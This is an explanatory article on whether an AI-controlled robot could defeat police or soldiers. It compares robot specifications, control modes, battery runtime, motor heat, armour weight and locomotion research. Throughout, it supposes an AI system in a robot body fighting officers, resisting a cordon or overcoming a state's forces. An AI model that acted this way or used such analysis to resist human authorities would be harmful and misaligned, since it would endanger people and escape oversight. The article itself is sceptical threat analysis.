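# Could an AI robot defeat police or soldiers? What robots can and cannot do in 2026

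## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

Police forces and armies already use robots to look into rooms, move explosives, carry supplies and, in Ukraine, to fight. Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system controlling a robot body could beat the officers or soldiers sent against it depends on which robot it is, how many there are, who supports them and what counts as defeat. One humanoid robot of a kind on sale in 2026, acting alone, might get past two surprised officers but would very probably lose to whoever came next. Hundreds of tracked and flying machines, with people to steer, repair and resupply them, would be harder to defeat, because armies already fight with such machines. Much of the disagreement on this subject seems to arise because one side pictures a lone android and the other pictures a drone army.

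"AI robot" is a loose term. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory report in *Physical AI* (2026) that their field has not agreed on a definition, and they propose defining it as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. This would include a neural network that turns camera images into leg movements, but not a chatbot that drafts a plan for a burglar. A bomb-disposal robot that a technician drives with a joystick also falls outside the definition, or nearly so.

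### Four levels of defeat

The lowest level is winning a first encounter, which means the robot escapes from the people who meet it first or puts them out of action. Humans have often done this. In North Hollywood in February 1997, two bank robbers with body armour and automatic rifles outgunned the Los Angeles patrol officers who had surrounded the bank. Tactical officers then joined the fight, and both robbers died that day.

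Holding out against a cordon is harder, because the police can block the exits and wait in shifts, while a battery-powered robot runs for a few hours. The Branch Davidian sect held its compound near Waco, Texas, against federal agents for 51 days in 1993, with stored food and its own walls. A robot would need enough charged batteries to last that long. Most sieges end much sooner, with the police in control. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, a police robot dog helped to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint, according to Slashdot's *More Than 60 US and Canadian Police Units*, a summary of a Bloomberg report.

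Winning a battle means taking or keeping ground against a military unit that is trying to prevent it. Overcoming a state's forces means leaving the state unable to field an army or police force that can resist. The Taliban won a battle in 2015 when they captured the Afghan city of Kunduz, but they lost the city within weeks. They overcame the state's forces in 2021, entering Kabul in August after the government's army had collapsed. Pay, supply, morale and the departure of American support explain why the second outcome differed from the first better than the course of any one fight does. So a robot force that won a battle would still have to replace its losses faster than the state replaced its own, which takes factories, spare parts and electricity.

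### The machines

A humanoid robot has two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) also requires a head and torso that carry the sensors, two arms that can work together, and hands that can shift an object within the grip. The paper sorts humanlike machines into four classes: a fixed upper body, an upper body on wheels, a walking robot without dexterous hands, and the full humanoid. It classes only the two types with legs as able to handle stairs, which matters if the officers are on another floor.

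The best-known cheap humanoid, Unitree's G1, does not meet that stricter standard. The Chinese manufacturer sells it from $13,500, but the base model has no finger joints. A three-fingered hand is an option on the research version, the G1 EDU, for which MIT records a quote of $60,000.

Quadrupeds, or robot dogs, have four legs and usually no arms, though makers sell an arm as an accessory. Police buy them mainly for the mobility that legs provide. DroneXL (2026) reported that when the Wichita police asked their city council for two in March 2026, the robots they already owned could work only on flat or nearly flat surfaces, while the new ones would climb stairs and open doors. An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) runs on wheels or tracks, and an operator usually controls it from a distance. Some UGVs are small enough for one person to lift, while military carriers can weigh more than a tonne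 and haul hundreds of kilograms. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft that its pilot steers through its own camera, often as a guided explosive. As a rough guide, it weighs a kilogram or two without its load, flies faster than 100 km/h and costs hundreds of dollars.

People usually have legged robots in mind, and the makers publish figures for them. The table's specifications come from Unitree for the G1 and the larger H2, Figure for its household humanoid, Boston Dynamics (2026) for the Atlas factory humanoid, Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* for its quadruped, and Ghost Robotics' *Versatility in Motion* for the Vision 60, a quadruped that armed forces use. Those for Phantom come from its maker, Foundation, a San Francisco start-up. The G1's speed is Unitree's claim, as quoted in Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot*. Spot's low price comes from Understanding AI and its high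 price from Fortune (2026). Phantom's price comes from ThePricer, which relays a report by The Next Web.

| Model | Type | Mass | Top speed | Payload | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | Humanoid | about 35 kg | over 2 m/s | about 2 kg (arm) | from $13,500 | Unitree, Dezeen |
| Unitree H2 | Humanoid | about 70 kg | not listed | 7 kg rated, 15 kg peak (arm) | on request | Unitree |
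| Figure 03 | Humanoid | 61 kg | 1.2 m/s | 20 kg | not listed | Figure |
| Phantom | Humanoid | 80 kg | 1.7 m/s | 20 or 40 kg | about $150,000 | Foundation, ThePricer |
| Atlas | Humanoid | 90 kg | not listed | 30 kg sustained, 50 kg briefly | not listed | Boston Dynamics |
| Spot | Quadruped | 34 kg | 1.6 m/s | 20 kg | $75,000 to $300,000 | Boston Dynamics, Understanding AI, Fortune |
| Vision 60 | Quadruped | 51 kg | 2.4 m/s | 10 kg | not listed | Ghost Robotics |

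A person walks at about 1.4 metres per second, so Figure's robot would fall behind a pedestrian, and any fit officer could outrun every robot in the table whose maker lists a speed. Unitree lists 3.3 m/s, a jogging pace, for another of its humanoids, the H1. In August 2026 Unitree released a video of a prototype humanoid nicknamed "Superman" that it says reaches 12.66 m/s, faster than any human sprinter. Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) reports that Unitree says the machine still needs a lot of improvement. Unlike the speed in that video, the speeds on sales sheets describe what a buyer gets.

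Payload figures also need careful reading. The G1's arm can hold about 2 kg, less than the weight of a loaded service rifle, and Unitree warns that the limit varies greatly with how far the arm reaches. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot may become less stable as its load increases. An infantry soldier commonly carries 30 kg or more. Phantom is the only humanoid here whose maker openly markets to the US military. Foundation's own page lists Phantom's payload as 40 kg in one place and 20 kg in another. Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025) gives 44 pounds (20 kg), which is probably the safer figure.

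Spot's price varies widely, partly because of the accessories buyers add. According to Slashdot, the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two, including accessories, compared with a starting price of around $100,000. Wichita sought $650,000 to buy two. At the low end of the market, a writer for Understanding AI bought a robot dog for $4,000. Price matters here mostly because it limits how many robots a given budget can put in the field, and dividing the budget by the list price alone will overstate that number.

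### Who or what is in control

An outside observer can judge a robot's mass and speed much more easily than who or what is steering it. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance over radio, satellite or cable. Autonomy is the share of a task that the robot does without a person steering it.

*Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper about driving robots over difficult ground, describes four modes between the two and stresses that there are no sharp boundaries between them. For example, a robot may have to climb a staircase. In direct teleoperation, the operator sends speed and steering commands, and the robot sends back sensor data and follows the commands even if they take it off the edge. Safeguarded teleoperation adds software that blocks moves onto ground it rates as impassable. In shared control, the software generates part of the motion and blends it with the operator's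 commands. Under supervised autonomy, the robot climbs by itself while a person watches and can step in.

Researchers do not agree on one scale for robot autonomy. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) contrasts two. Beer and colleagues grade a robot by how far it can sense, plan and act, and want the difficulty and risk of the task to count, while Kim and colleagues use six categories that leave difficulty out. A maker can therefore call a robot "fully autonomous" without telling readers much. For example, the robot may walk without help but depend entirely on a person to decide where it walks.

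The level of autonomy also shifts within a single job. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) describes a household study in which participants mostly chose full autonomy for easy chores and switched to partial autonomy when a chore needed judgement, such as deciding whether an object on the floor was rubbish or somebody's property. Deciding whether a man in a doorway is a soldier, a police officer or a neighbour is a much bigger judgement.

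A film of a robot opening a door seldom shows whether a person is steering it, and *Teleopit* (2026) helps explain why. Teleopit is a system for steering a humanoid's whole body. It takes the operator's movements as a reference motion, and a separate program, the motion tracker, makes the robot follow that motion. To test autonomy, the researchers trained neural networks on recordings of human operators, then replaced the operator with a network and left the tracker and the rest of the control software unchanged. In both cases, a camera would film the same robot, moved by the same tracker.

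Manufacturers build robots to switch between control modes. Boston Dynamics lists three for Atlas: autonomous, teleoperated through a virtual-reality headset, and steered from a tablet. Operators of the Vision 60 can change between direct control, a follow-me function and automatic patrol during a mission, according to *Vision 60 Version 5.4 Q-UGV*, a description by UMBC, a university that bought the robot. A two-minute clip of either robot could show it in all of its modes.

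None of this need involve deceit. *CHILD (Controller for Humanoid Imitation and Live Demonstration)* (2025) describes teleoperation as a common way to bridge the gap in what robots can do alone, and as a source of the demonstrations from which they learn. Research on human-robot interaction has a standard method, the "Wizard of Oz" setup, in which a hidden person plays part of the machine. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) found it in studies of robots that run on large language models. But claims of autonomy do need evidence from outside the film about where the operator was, whether a radio link was live, and how many attempts failed before the one on screen. Figure says that its robot does laundry and dishes "all autonomously", but this is a maker's claim about its own product. The robot runs on Figure's own vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera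 images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that a rival home humanoid, 1X's $20,000 NEO, still needs human help with its chores.

The control mode changes who is fighting. If a teleoperated robot defeats an officer, a person using a tool has defeated the officer. Such a robot benefits from human judgement but depends on a radio link that the other side can jam by drowning the signal in noise, so that commands or video do not get through. An autonomous robot can carry on without the link but must rely on its own software. In an intermediate case, an AI system on a distant computer could replace the operator and control many robots at once, though jamming would cut it off just as it would a human. For now, government buyers mostly ask for teleoperated robots. US Immigration and Customs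 Enforcement plans to spend up to $2 million on Spot robots that its staff would operate remotely for inspection and hazard assessment, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026).

### The opposition

Two patrol officers would normally arrive first. In the United States they carry pistols, an electric stun weapon and light body armour, and often have a rifle or shotgun in the car. In Britain most patrol officers carry no firearm. Officers reach an urgent call within minutes in a city but can take far longer in the countryside. Their radio is the most useful thing they carry because it lets them call for help, and they would very likely have done so before a robot could defeat them both.

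A police tactical team, known in the United States as SWAT, brings perhaps a dozen or more officers with rifles, heavier armour, shields and tools for forcing doors, along with marksmen and often an armoured vehicle. Many American teams are part-time, and their members have to leave other duties and assemble, so outside the largest cities a team can be expected to take half an hour to an hour or more to arrive. The team may well bring a robot too. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, according to Slashdot. Tactical officers are also trained to wait, which is the most important skill in a siege.

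An infantry squad in the US Army has nine soldiers (a leader and two teams of four) armed with rifles, light machine guns and grenade launchers. One team fires to keep the enemy under cover while the other moves. The squad is about the size of a police team, but police officers use force to make an arrest or protect a life, while soldiers in war may destroy a target on sight. In a war zone the squad may already be there. In a country at peace, the government would first have to decide to call out troops, and most democracies set legal conditions on that, so soldiers would take hours or days to arrive.

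The squad is also the smallest part of a much larger force, which has drones that search and strike, artillery with a range of tens of kilometres, and electronic-warfare units that jam radio links and satellite navigation. At the front, this force can hit a target minutes after a drone spots it. A robot attacked this way may never come within sight of a soldier, in which case its strength and agility at close quarters would matter very little. Away from the front, the same force needs days or weeks to assemble, and few governments would shell one of their own towns to stop a robot in a warehouse.

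### The kinds of evidence

No single body of evidence covers all four levels. Physical calculation comes closest to certainty, because a battery holds a known amount of energy and a motor sheds heat at a known rate, whatever software is running. It can rule a feat out, but it can't establish that a robot would manage a feat that physics allows. Laboratory tests fill part of that gap, since researchers count successes and failures under conditions they describe, but the tests rarely include someone trying to knock the robot over and take its battery. Factories and warehouses are the best source on breakdowns because their robots work for months, though on flat floors and with a technician nearby.

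Races, shows and military trials put robots to use outside the laboratory, but the organisers choose the course and often the footage. Unlike the robots in these events, those in the war in Ukraine face an armed enemy who adapts. However, they are mostly wheeled, tracked or flying machines with human operators, and both armies have reasons to publicise successes and keep quiet about losses. Police cases are real confrontations documented in court files and the press, but they are few, and the robot is nearly always on the side of the police.

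The fourth level is a whole state's forces, for which only models and forecasts are available. Their results follow from the modeller's assumptions about numbers, reliability and supply. Starting a forecast with ten million working humanoids, for example, largely determines the answer.

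## What batteries, heat and armour allow

Anyone with a robot's data sheet can estimate how long it will run and how far it will walk. Two formulas are enough:

runtime = usable energy / average power

range = usable energy / (cost of transport × mass × g)

Runtime is in hours if energy is in watt-hours (Wh) and power is in watts. Cost of transport is the energy a machine uses divided by its weight and by the distance it travels. It has no unit, and a lower value means the machine is more efficient. In the range formula, g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s², and energy must be in joules (1 Wh is 3,600 joules).

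According to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, the pack in the Figure 03 household humanoid holds 2.3 kWh and runs the robot for five hours "at peak performance", an average draw of 460 W. A full day at that draw takes about 11 kWh. Good lithium-ion cells store around 250 Wh/kg, so the cells for one day would weigh about 44 kg, on a robot that weighs 61 kg and has a rated payload of 20 kg. The pack's casing of stamped steel and die-cast aluminium adds more weight. At 180 Wh/kg, a plausible value for a whole pack, a day's supply would weigh about as much as the robot.

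Soldiers' rations hold nearly nine times as much energy per kilogram as the battery cells. Three US field rations weigh roughly 2 kg and contain about 3,750 kilocalories, or 4.4 kWh. Several litres of water bring the daily load to perhaps 6 kg or more. The comparison is a little unfair to the robot, because the 11 kWh assumes 24 hours of activity and soldiers sleep, but 16 hours would still take 29 kg of cells. A soldier can also miss a day's meals and keep fighting, though badly, while a robot stops when its battery is empty.

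### Why a robot uses power while standing still

A tracked vehicle can park and use almost no power, but a humanoid standing on slightly bent legs needs power to hold itself up. Its knee and hip motors produce torque only while current runs through their windings. While the robot stands still, the motors do no mechanical work, so all the electricity they use turns into heat.

Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026), in *Stay Seated*, measured the power draw of a Unitree G1 that they had taught to move about on an office chair. The robot drew 111 W standing and 101 W sitting. They ran only one 60-second trial per posture, so the exact difference is unreliable. But if sitting saves only about 10 W, most of the standing draw probably goes to computers, sensors and motor electronics rather than to holding the body up. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a consistent result in *X2-N*. Their 31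 kg humanoid drew 74 W from its battery while standing for five minutes, and less than half a watt of that was mechanical power at the joints.

Liu and colleagues identify motors and onboard graphics processors as the two largest users of power in a humanoid. Running more AI on board therefore shortens the robot's runtime. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a common robot computer, can draw up to 60 W. Adding one at full power to a standing G1 would cut the robot's runtime on its 421 Wh battery from 3.8 hours to about 2.5. The newer Jetson Thor can draw 130 W, which would cut it to about 1.7 hours. Moving the computing to a distant server saves power but exposes the robot to jamming.

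### Claimed runtimes and measured ones

Published runtimes are hard to compare because they rarely refer to the same activity. *Humanoid Robots and Lithium-ion Batteries* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), an article from the research firm Interact Analysis, lists Tesla's Optimus V2 with the same 2.3 kWh battery capacity as Figure's robot but only about two hours of "dynamic" use. If both runtimes are right, either Optimus draws two and a half times as much power for comparable activity, or Figure's "peak performance" is less demanding than the term suggests. Some specifications don't even match the runtime to a battery. *Fauna Sprout* (2026), which describes a 23 kg humanoid for developers, lists a runtime of 3 to 3.5 hours beside two batteries, one with twice the capacity of the other.

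Ségas, Opra and colleagues walked a Unitree Go2 quadruped until it stopped, and their paper, *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026), provides the most useful measured values. The power draw in the table is energy divided by runtime, except where the researchers measured power directly.

| Robot | Load | Runtime | Average draw | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
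| Figure 03 | "Peak performance", not defined | 5 h | 460 W | Maker's claim | Figure |
| Optimus V2 | "Dynamic" | about 2 h | about 1,150 W | Analysts' figure | Zhu and Wang |
| Unitree H1 | Static | under 4 h | over 216 W | Analysts' figure | Zhu and Wang |
| Unitree G1 | Standing | 3.8 h | 111 W | Measured for 60 s, then extrapolated | Yanagida and colleagues |
| Unitree Go2 | 1 m/s with 5 kg, ordinary controller | 19 min | 244 W | Measured, stopped by heat | Ségas and colleagues |
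| Unitree Go2 | 1 m/s with 5 kg, heat-aware controller | 2.9 h | 142 W | Measured, battery empty | Ségas and colleagues |

The two Go2 rows describe the same model with the same load at the same speed. The runs differed only in software and room temperature, which was four degrees higher for the longer run. Unitree advertises a battery life of about two hours for the G1. That is less than the standing figure, but the next calculation suggests it is more than the robot would manage at a steady walk.

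### How far the charge goes

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a measured cost of transport of 0.44 to 0.58 for a G1 commanded to walk forward at 1.2 m/s, depending on which of four controllers it used. With a 421 Wh battery and a mass of 33 kg, the range formula gives 8 to 10.6 km. However, the measurement counts only mechanical power at the joints, leaving out the computers and the heat lost in the motors. Adding the 111 W standing draw as a rough allowance for these reduces the range to 5 to 6.5 km and the runtime to 1.25 to 1.5 hours. An infantry unit on foot can cover several times that distance in a day with full packs.

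People walk at a cost of transport of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, counting the energy in their food. Ségas and colleagues measured the loaded Go2's total energy use at the battery and found a cost of transport of 1.24 with the ordinary controller and 0.71 with the better one.

A good part of the gap is therefore software, which improves faster than batteries do. Choi and colleagues got a 16% saving on the physical G1 by training its controller for a time in a simulation with tilted gravity, as if the robot were walking downhill, but only when they also trained it on recordings of human walking. Without the recordings, the saving was no larger than the variation between trials. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect on BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid. Its controller treats energy use as a hard limit rather than one goal among many, and it used less than half the energy of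 a standard learned controller and about a sixth of that of an older, model-based one. A full-sized humanoid may gain less, because BRUCE is small and the older controller may have been easy to beat. Improving the walking controller also doesn't reduce the power that the computers and sensors use.

### Keeping one post manned

Keeping a robot at a door around the clock takes more than one robot, because each has to leave its post to charge. The number needed is the length of a full cycle (running, travelling and charging) divided by the time on post per cycle, rounded up.

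Figure gives a fast-charging rate of 2 kW, so adding 2.3 kWh takes at least 1.15 hours. In practice it takes longer, because charging slows as the cells fill. The table uses the 1.15-hour minimum. The table's two-hour case combines the runtime that Zhu and Wang report for Optimus with the same charging time.

| Runtime | Distance to charger | Time on post per cycle | Full cycle | Robots for one post | Robots for ten posts |
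|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 h | At the post | 5 h | 6.15 h | 2 | 13 |
| 5 h | 15 minutes' walk | 4.5 h | 6.15 h | 2 | 14 |
| 2 h | At the post | 2 h | 3.15 h | 2 | 16 |
| 2 h | 15 minutes' walk | 1.5 h | 3.15 h | 3 | 21 |

With a charger nearby, robots compare well with human guards, who need three people per post to cover it around the clock in eight-hour shifts, before allowing for leave and illness. Figure-type robots covering ten posts would draw about 5 kW on average, which a modest generator can supply. This calculation leaves out breakdowns, which increase the number of robots needed.

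Without the charger, each robot can work for only one battery charge. Keeping one robot at a post for a day takes five robots with a five-hour runtime or twelve with a two-hour runtime, and a week takes 34 or 84. Spare battery packs cost less than spare robots, but they would have to store all the energy the robot uses. Running one robot at 460 W for 51 days, the length of the Waco siege, would take about 560 kWh, which requires more than two tonnes of cells. The FBI cut off the compound's electricity during that siege, and police surrounding a building with a robot inside would presumably do the same.

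A robot can save power by resting, though. Ségas and colleagues measured 44 W on a Go2 resting on a stand with its motors limp, about a third of its draw when walking well. If a robot shut down everything except a small sensor and drew 5 W, it could wait for more than three days on the G1's battery. It would be holding out only in the narrow sense of remaining in the building with some charge left. It could not patrol or watch several entrances, and it would have an hour or two of activity once it woke. Officers prepared to maintain a cordon and wait would be inconvenienced more than defeated.

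### Heat, cold and water

Energy limits how many hours a robot can work, but its motors can overheat in minutes or even seconds. The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque, so a joint pushing twice as hard produces four times the heat. Compact legs release that heat slowly. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) warns that the peak torques in specifications often reflect bursts of under half a second, whereas climbing stairs or lifting repeatedly takes minutes of continuous effort. A robot can therefore be much weaker in a long struggle than its specifications suggest.

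The Go2 that stopped after 19 minutes did so because one motor had reached about 86 °C, at which point the robot shuts down to protect itself. It had used about 77 Wh, less than a fifth of what it drew from a full battery under the better controller. That controller was trained with a penalty on the temperature that the hottest motors would eventually reach. It made the robot walk more upright, which reduced the load on the lower-leg motors, and the hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown threshold until the battery ran out.

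Other groups have also had robots overheat, and have reduced the problem in much the same way. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, extended a loaded robot's run from about 7 minutes to over 27. Robots with wheels for feet can overheat too, because their legs still carry the body. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation*, tested a wheeled version of the Go2. It overheated after 34 minutes with the maker's controller, but its hottest motor levelled off at around 60 °C with a learned one.

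Running is harder on the motors than walking. Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, prepared a G1 for athletics events. At first, its motors cut out after about 50 metres and it fell. They retrained the running controller to use less hip torque, fitted metal plates to conduct heat away, and added a speed limiter. In a 100-metre sprint, the motor electronics still heated from 52 °C to 120 °C in 22 seconds, ten degrees below the automatic cutoff. At a slower pace, the robot ran for nearly eight minutes and finished with the electronics at 119 °C.

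A first encounter with two officers may last only a minute or two, so heat would not necessarily stop a robot unless it had just sprinted to get there. Grappling is more likely to overheat it. The improved controllers learned to walk or run steadily and spread the effort over many joints, while pinning a struggling adult would load a few joints heavily and unpredictably. Arms built for sustained work can do better. The pair in *RAIPAL* (2026) each moved a 5 kg disc for 25 minutes without a break, though a person weighs far more than that. The main cause of energy loss also varies from joint to joint. In *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, Deniz, Vega and Parsons (2026) found that it was friction in most of the G1's arm joints, but resistance in the copper windings in the elbow and one shoulder joint.

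Hot weather reduces the torque a robot's motors can sustain. A motor with a limit of 86 °C can warm up by 64 degrees in a 22 °C room but by only 46 degrees on a 40 °C day. On the hot day it can shed about 28% less heat, which reduces its continuous torque by roughly 15%. Cold weather helps the motors shed heat, but lithium-ion cells can lose a fifth or more of their capacity well below freezing. Charging them below 0 °C can damage them permanently, so a robot at a winter post needs a warm place to charge.

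Whether a robot can tolerate water depends mostly on its design. *Fauna Sprout* limits its robot to indoor use, between 10 and 30 °C and without condensation. Makers of military robots seal them against rain and dust, but sealing adds weight and can trap heat from the motors.

### What armour weighs

The mass of armour is its mass per square metre times the area it covers. Body armour is the nearest guide to mass per square metre. Soft aramid panels that stop common pistol rounds weigh about 6 kg/m². Hard plates that stop ordinary rifle rounds weigh around 30 kg/m², and plates made to stop armour-piercing rounds weigh more. A person of Figure 03's height and mass has about 1.7 m² of skin, and the robot's outer surface area should be similar.

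| Area covered | Pistol protection | Rifle protection |
|---|---|---|
| Front and back of torso, 0.35 m² | 2 kg | 10.5 kg |
| Whole surface, 1.7 m² | 10 kg | 51 kg |

Rifle protection for the torso alone would use up half of the robot's 20 kg payload. Protection for the whole body would weigh 50 kg, two and a half times the payload. For the smaller G1, with perhaps 1.1 m² of surface, full rifle protection would weigh 33 kg, almost as much as the robot itself. In practice, armour could not cover the whole surface, because rigid plates would stop the joints from bending and block the cameras.

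Armour shortens runtime less than one might expect. If 150 W of Figure 03's 460 W goes to electronics and the rest rises in proportion to total mass, rifle plates on the torso would cut runtime from five hours to about four and a half. Full rifle armour would cut it to a little over three hours, if the legs could carry it at all. Heat is the more serious problem. It grows with the square of the torque, so adding 10.5 kg of plates to a 61 kg robot would increase heat in the leg motors by about 37%, and adding 51 kg of full armour would more than triple it.

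The 5 kg payload that Ségas and colleagues tested, about 30% of the Go2's own mass, is a fair stand-in for armour, which they did not test. With the ordinary controller, the unloaded robot lasted 111 minutes on a factory circuit that included a steep staircase. With the payload, it lasted 19 minutes on a flat floor. The heat-aware controller lasted 193 minutes unloaded on the circuit and 174 minutes loaded on the flat floor, so good software can recover most of the loss at that weight. Unlike a compact payload, however, armour also covers the motors. In the researchers' thermal model, air flowing past at 1 m/s increases direct cooling of the front-leg motors by half. Plates or padding over the legs would reduce that cooling.

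Armour's effect on balance is harder to quantify. Plates on the chest raise the centre of mass and make the robot slower to catch itself after a shove. Learned controllers also tend to work poorly on bodies unlike those they trained on, which is why Ségas and colleagues varied the payload from 0 to 5 kg during training and shifted the body's centre of mass by up to 5 cm. A humanoid with 15 kg of plates bolted on might well fall more often if its controller were not retrained.

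A robot has one advantage over a soldier here, because it does not bleed and a designer can put its battery and computer close together behind a single plate. Figure says that its battery pack survives a one-metre drop onto concrete and releases no flame when one cell fails, but that claim does not cover rifle fire. The legs remain exposed, and a biped falls if it loses a knee. Tracked vehicles avoid most of these problems. A carrier built to haul hundreds of kilograms can take 5 m² of rifle-grade plate, about 150 kg, and stay upright.

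### Ways round the battery

Swapping batteries is the simplest remedy, and Zhu and Wang say Fourier Intelligence, Leju Robotics and Apptronik are deploying it. A swap takes a few minutes instead of the hour or more needed for charging, so one robot can do the work of two. But the robot still uses just as much energy, so someone has to bring a charged pack with at least 9 kg of cells through the cordon or up to the front every five hours.

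The other options are meant to carry more energy per kilogram. The masses below are rough calculations, based on typical engineering values, for supplying Figure 03's 460 W for 24 hours. They ignore the extra power needed to carry the source itself.

| Source | Mass for one day | Noise and heat | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion cells, 250 Wh/kg | 44 kg | Silent, little heat | Any mains socket |
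| Denser cells, 400 Wh/kg | 28 kg | Silent, little heat | Few suppliers, high price |
| Hydrogen fuel cell | 15 to 20 kg | Quiet, about 0.5 kW of heat | Compressed hydrogen |
| Petrol generator | about 20 kg | Loud, over 2 kW of heat, exhaust | Petrol |

Cells that store more energy per kilogram would be the most convenient way to extend a robot's running time, since nothing else about the robot has to change. At 400 Wh/kg, a pack with the same mass of cells as Figure's would last eight hours instead of five. Zhu and Wang report that two Chinese humanoids, XPENG's IRON and EngineAI's T800, have appeared with solid-state batteries, which replace the liquid between the electrodes with a solid and could have higher energy density. They also report that some battery suppliers' investments don't match their announcements. Figure claims a 94% rise in energy density over three generations of its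 own packs, but its first robot carried bulky modules in a backpack, so some of that rise probably came from better packaging, a gain a company can only make once.

Hydrogen holds so much energy that 0.7 kg would last the day, even with half of it lost as heat. But the high-pressure tank weighs 11 kg or more and would be dangerous to carry in a gunfight. Petrol is easier to find. A day's supply weighs only about 5.5 kg, and since the generator weighs the same however long it runs, each further day adds 5.5 kg rather than another 44 kg. But a small generator wastes most of its fuel as heat, which makes it easy to spot with a thermal camera, and its exhaust is poisonous indoors. The US Marines tried LS3, a large, engine-driven, four-legged load carrier from Boston Dynamics, but shelved it in 2015, partly because the noise would have given away their position. An engine suits a robot that works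 outdoors some way from the enemy much better than one that has to hide in a building.

Wheels reduce the energy a robot uses to move. Ning and colleagues could test this on a single machine, because X2-N can turn its feet into wheels. When they commanded 1.0 m/s, it drew 173 W walking and 111 W rolling with straight knees. Its cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance, was 1.65 on foot and 0.32 on wheels. That fivefold difference overstates the advantage of wheels because the robot walked much more slowly than it rolled, so its computers ran for longer over each metre. Judging by the energy figures, it averaged only about 0.34 m/s walking, well short of the command, and slightly exceeded the command when rolling. Two other runs from the same data give a fairer comparison, because the robot walked at about 0.41 m/s and rolled at about 0.45 m/s. The costs of transport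 were then 1.00 and 0.67, so wheels saved a third of the energy.

The saving should grow with speed, since the computers then account for less of the total, and it comes without extra noise, heat or fuel. But an ordinary wheeled machine can't handle stairs, ladders or rubble. X2-N has both wheels and feet, but in full-weight tests it failed 3 of 30 changes from wheels to feet. The researchers list loose screws, overheated joints and low battery power among the causes of failure. Over open ground, a wheeled or tracked vehicle can carry more battery, more armour or an engine and still use less energy per kilogram moved than a legged machine.

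## What laboratory tests show about movement, hands and judgement

Even with a full battery and cool motors, a robot needs software to control its legs and hands. Engineers used to write walking controllers from equations for the body and its contact with the ground. Most groups now train a neural network in simulation, and humanoids, which could only shuffle ten years ago, can run and do backflips. Hands have improved more slowly. Searching a building takes legs, hands and some judgement about who is behind each door. Laboratory tests provide the most evidence about legs, less about hands and the least about judgement.

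### How robots learn to move

In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to control a robot by trial and error, guided by a score. The network reads the robot's joint angles and body tilt and sends target angles to the motors, often 50 times a second. It gains points when the robot moves at the commanded speed, for example, and loses them when the robot falls or strains a motor. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. The robot falls thousands of times early in training, so training takes place in a simulator, where thousands of copies can practise at once without damaging a real robot.

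A simulator never exactly reproduces a real robot's friction, motor delays or part weights, and a robot whose control network exploits those errors will fall over in the real world. *Physical AI* lists this transfer from simulation to reality among the field's main concerns, along with reliability and long-term deployment. Researchers usually deal with it by varying the uncertain quantities from one simulated robot to the next. The network then has to learn movements that work across the whole range, which should include the real robot's values.

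Many humanoids learn to punch, dance and perform martial-arts routines by copying recordings of people. Engineers record a person with motion capture, scale the movement to the robot's proportions, and reward the network for matching it from moment to moment without falling. The recording supplies the sequence of movements, so the network only has to keep its balance while following it, and doesn't learn when to throw a punch or at whom.

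Handling objects is harder. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) observe that "humanoid kung fu and backflips are solved before they can open doors" with only a colour camera. Their method, DoorMan, taught a humanoid to open doors this way in three training stages. First, a "teacher" network practised in simulation with information no real robot has, such as the exact position of the handle. It initially learned to avoid the handle, because it lost points for collisions when its early grasps were clumsy. The researchers solved this by saving snapshots of the simulation whenever a robot reached a new step of the task, and starting some later attempts from there.

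In the second stage, a "student" network learned to copy the teacher using only a camera image and data from the robot's joints. It succeeded 50 to 70% of the time, since it lacked some of the information the teacher had. In the third stage it trained without the teacher, scored mainly on whether the robot got through the door, and reached 81 to 86%, partly by learning to keep the handle in view. All these figures come from simulation. Varied scenery in training was essential. Networks trained only on plain grey surfaces succeeded 5 to 20% of the time on unfamiliar doors.

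### Rough ground, shoves and falls

Quadruped robots have been able to walk over rough ground for several years. In results published in 2022, one from ETH Zurich walked a 2.2 km mountain trail in 78 minutes without falling, though people had to change its battery on the way. Quadrupeds can also manage stairs, as Ségas and colleagues' Go2 did on its factory circuit.

Humanoids have less margin for error because they have two feet and a high centre of mass. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, a doctoral thesis by Calvert (2026), is one of the most detailed accounts of their failures. ("Loco-manipulation" means moving about and handling things in the same task.) It covers a decade of work at IHMC, a research institute in Florida. In an early result, a humanoid called Nadia crossed 5.3 metres of rough terrain at 0.079 m/s, using its own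 sensors to choose each foothold. This was more than three times as fast as the earlier system Calvert compares it with, but he estimates that a person would walk it at about 0.7 m/s. Robots with learned controllers can now cross rough ground much faster than Nadia did.

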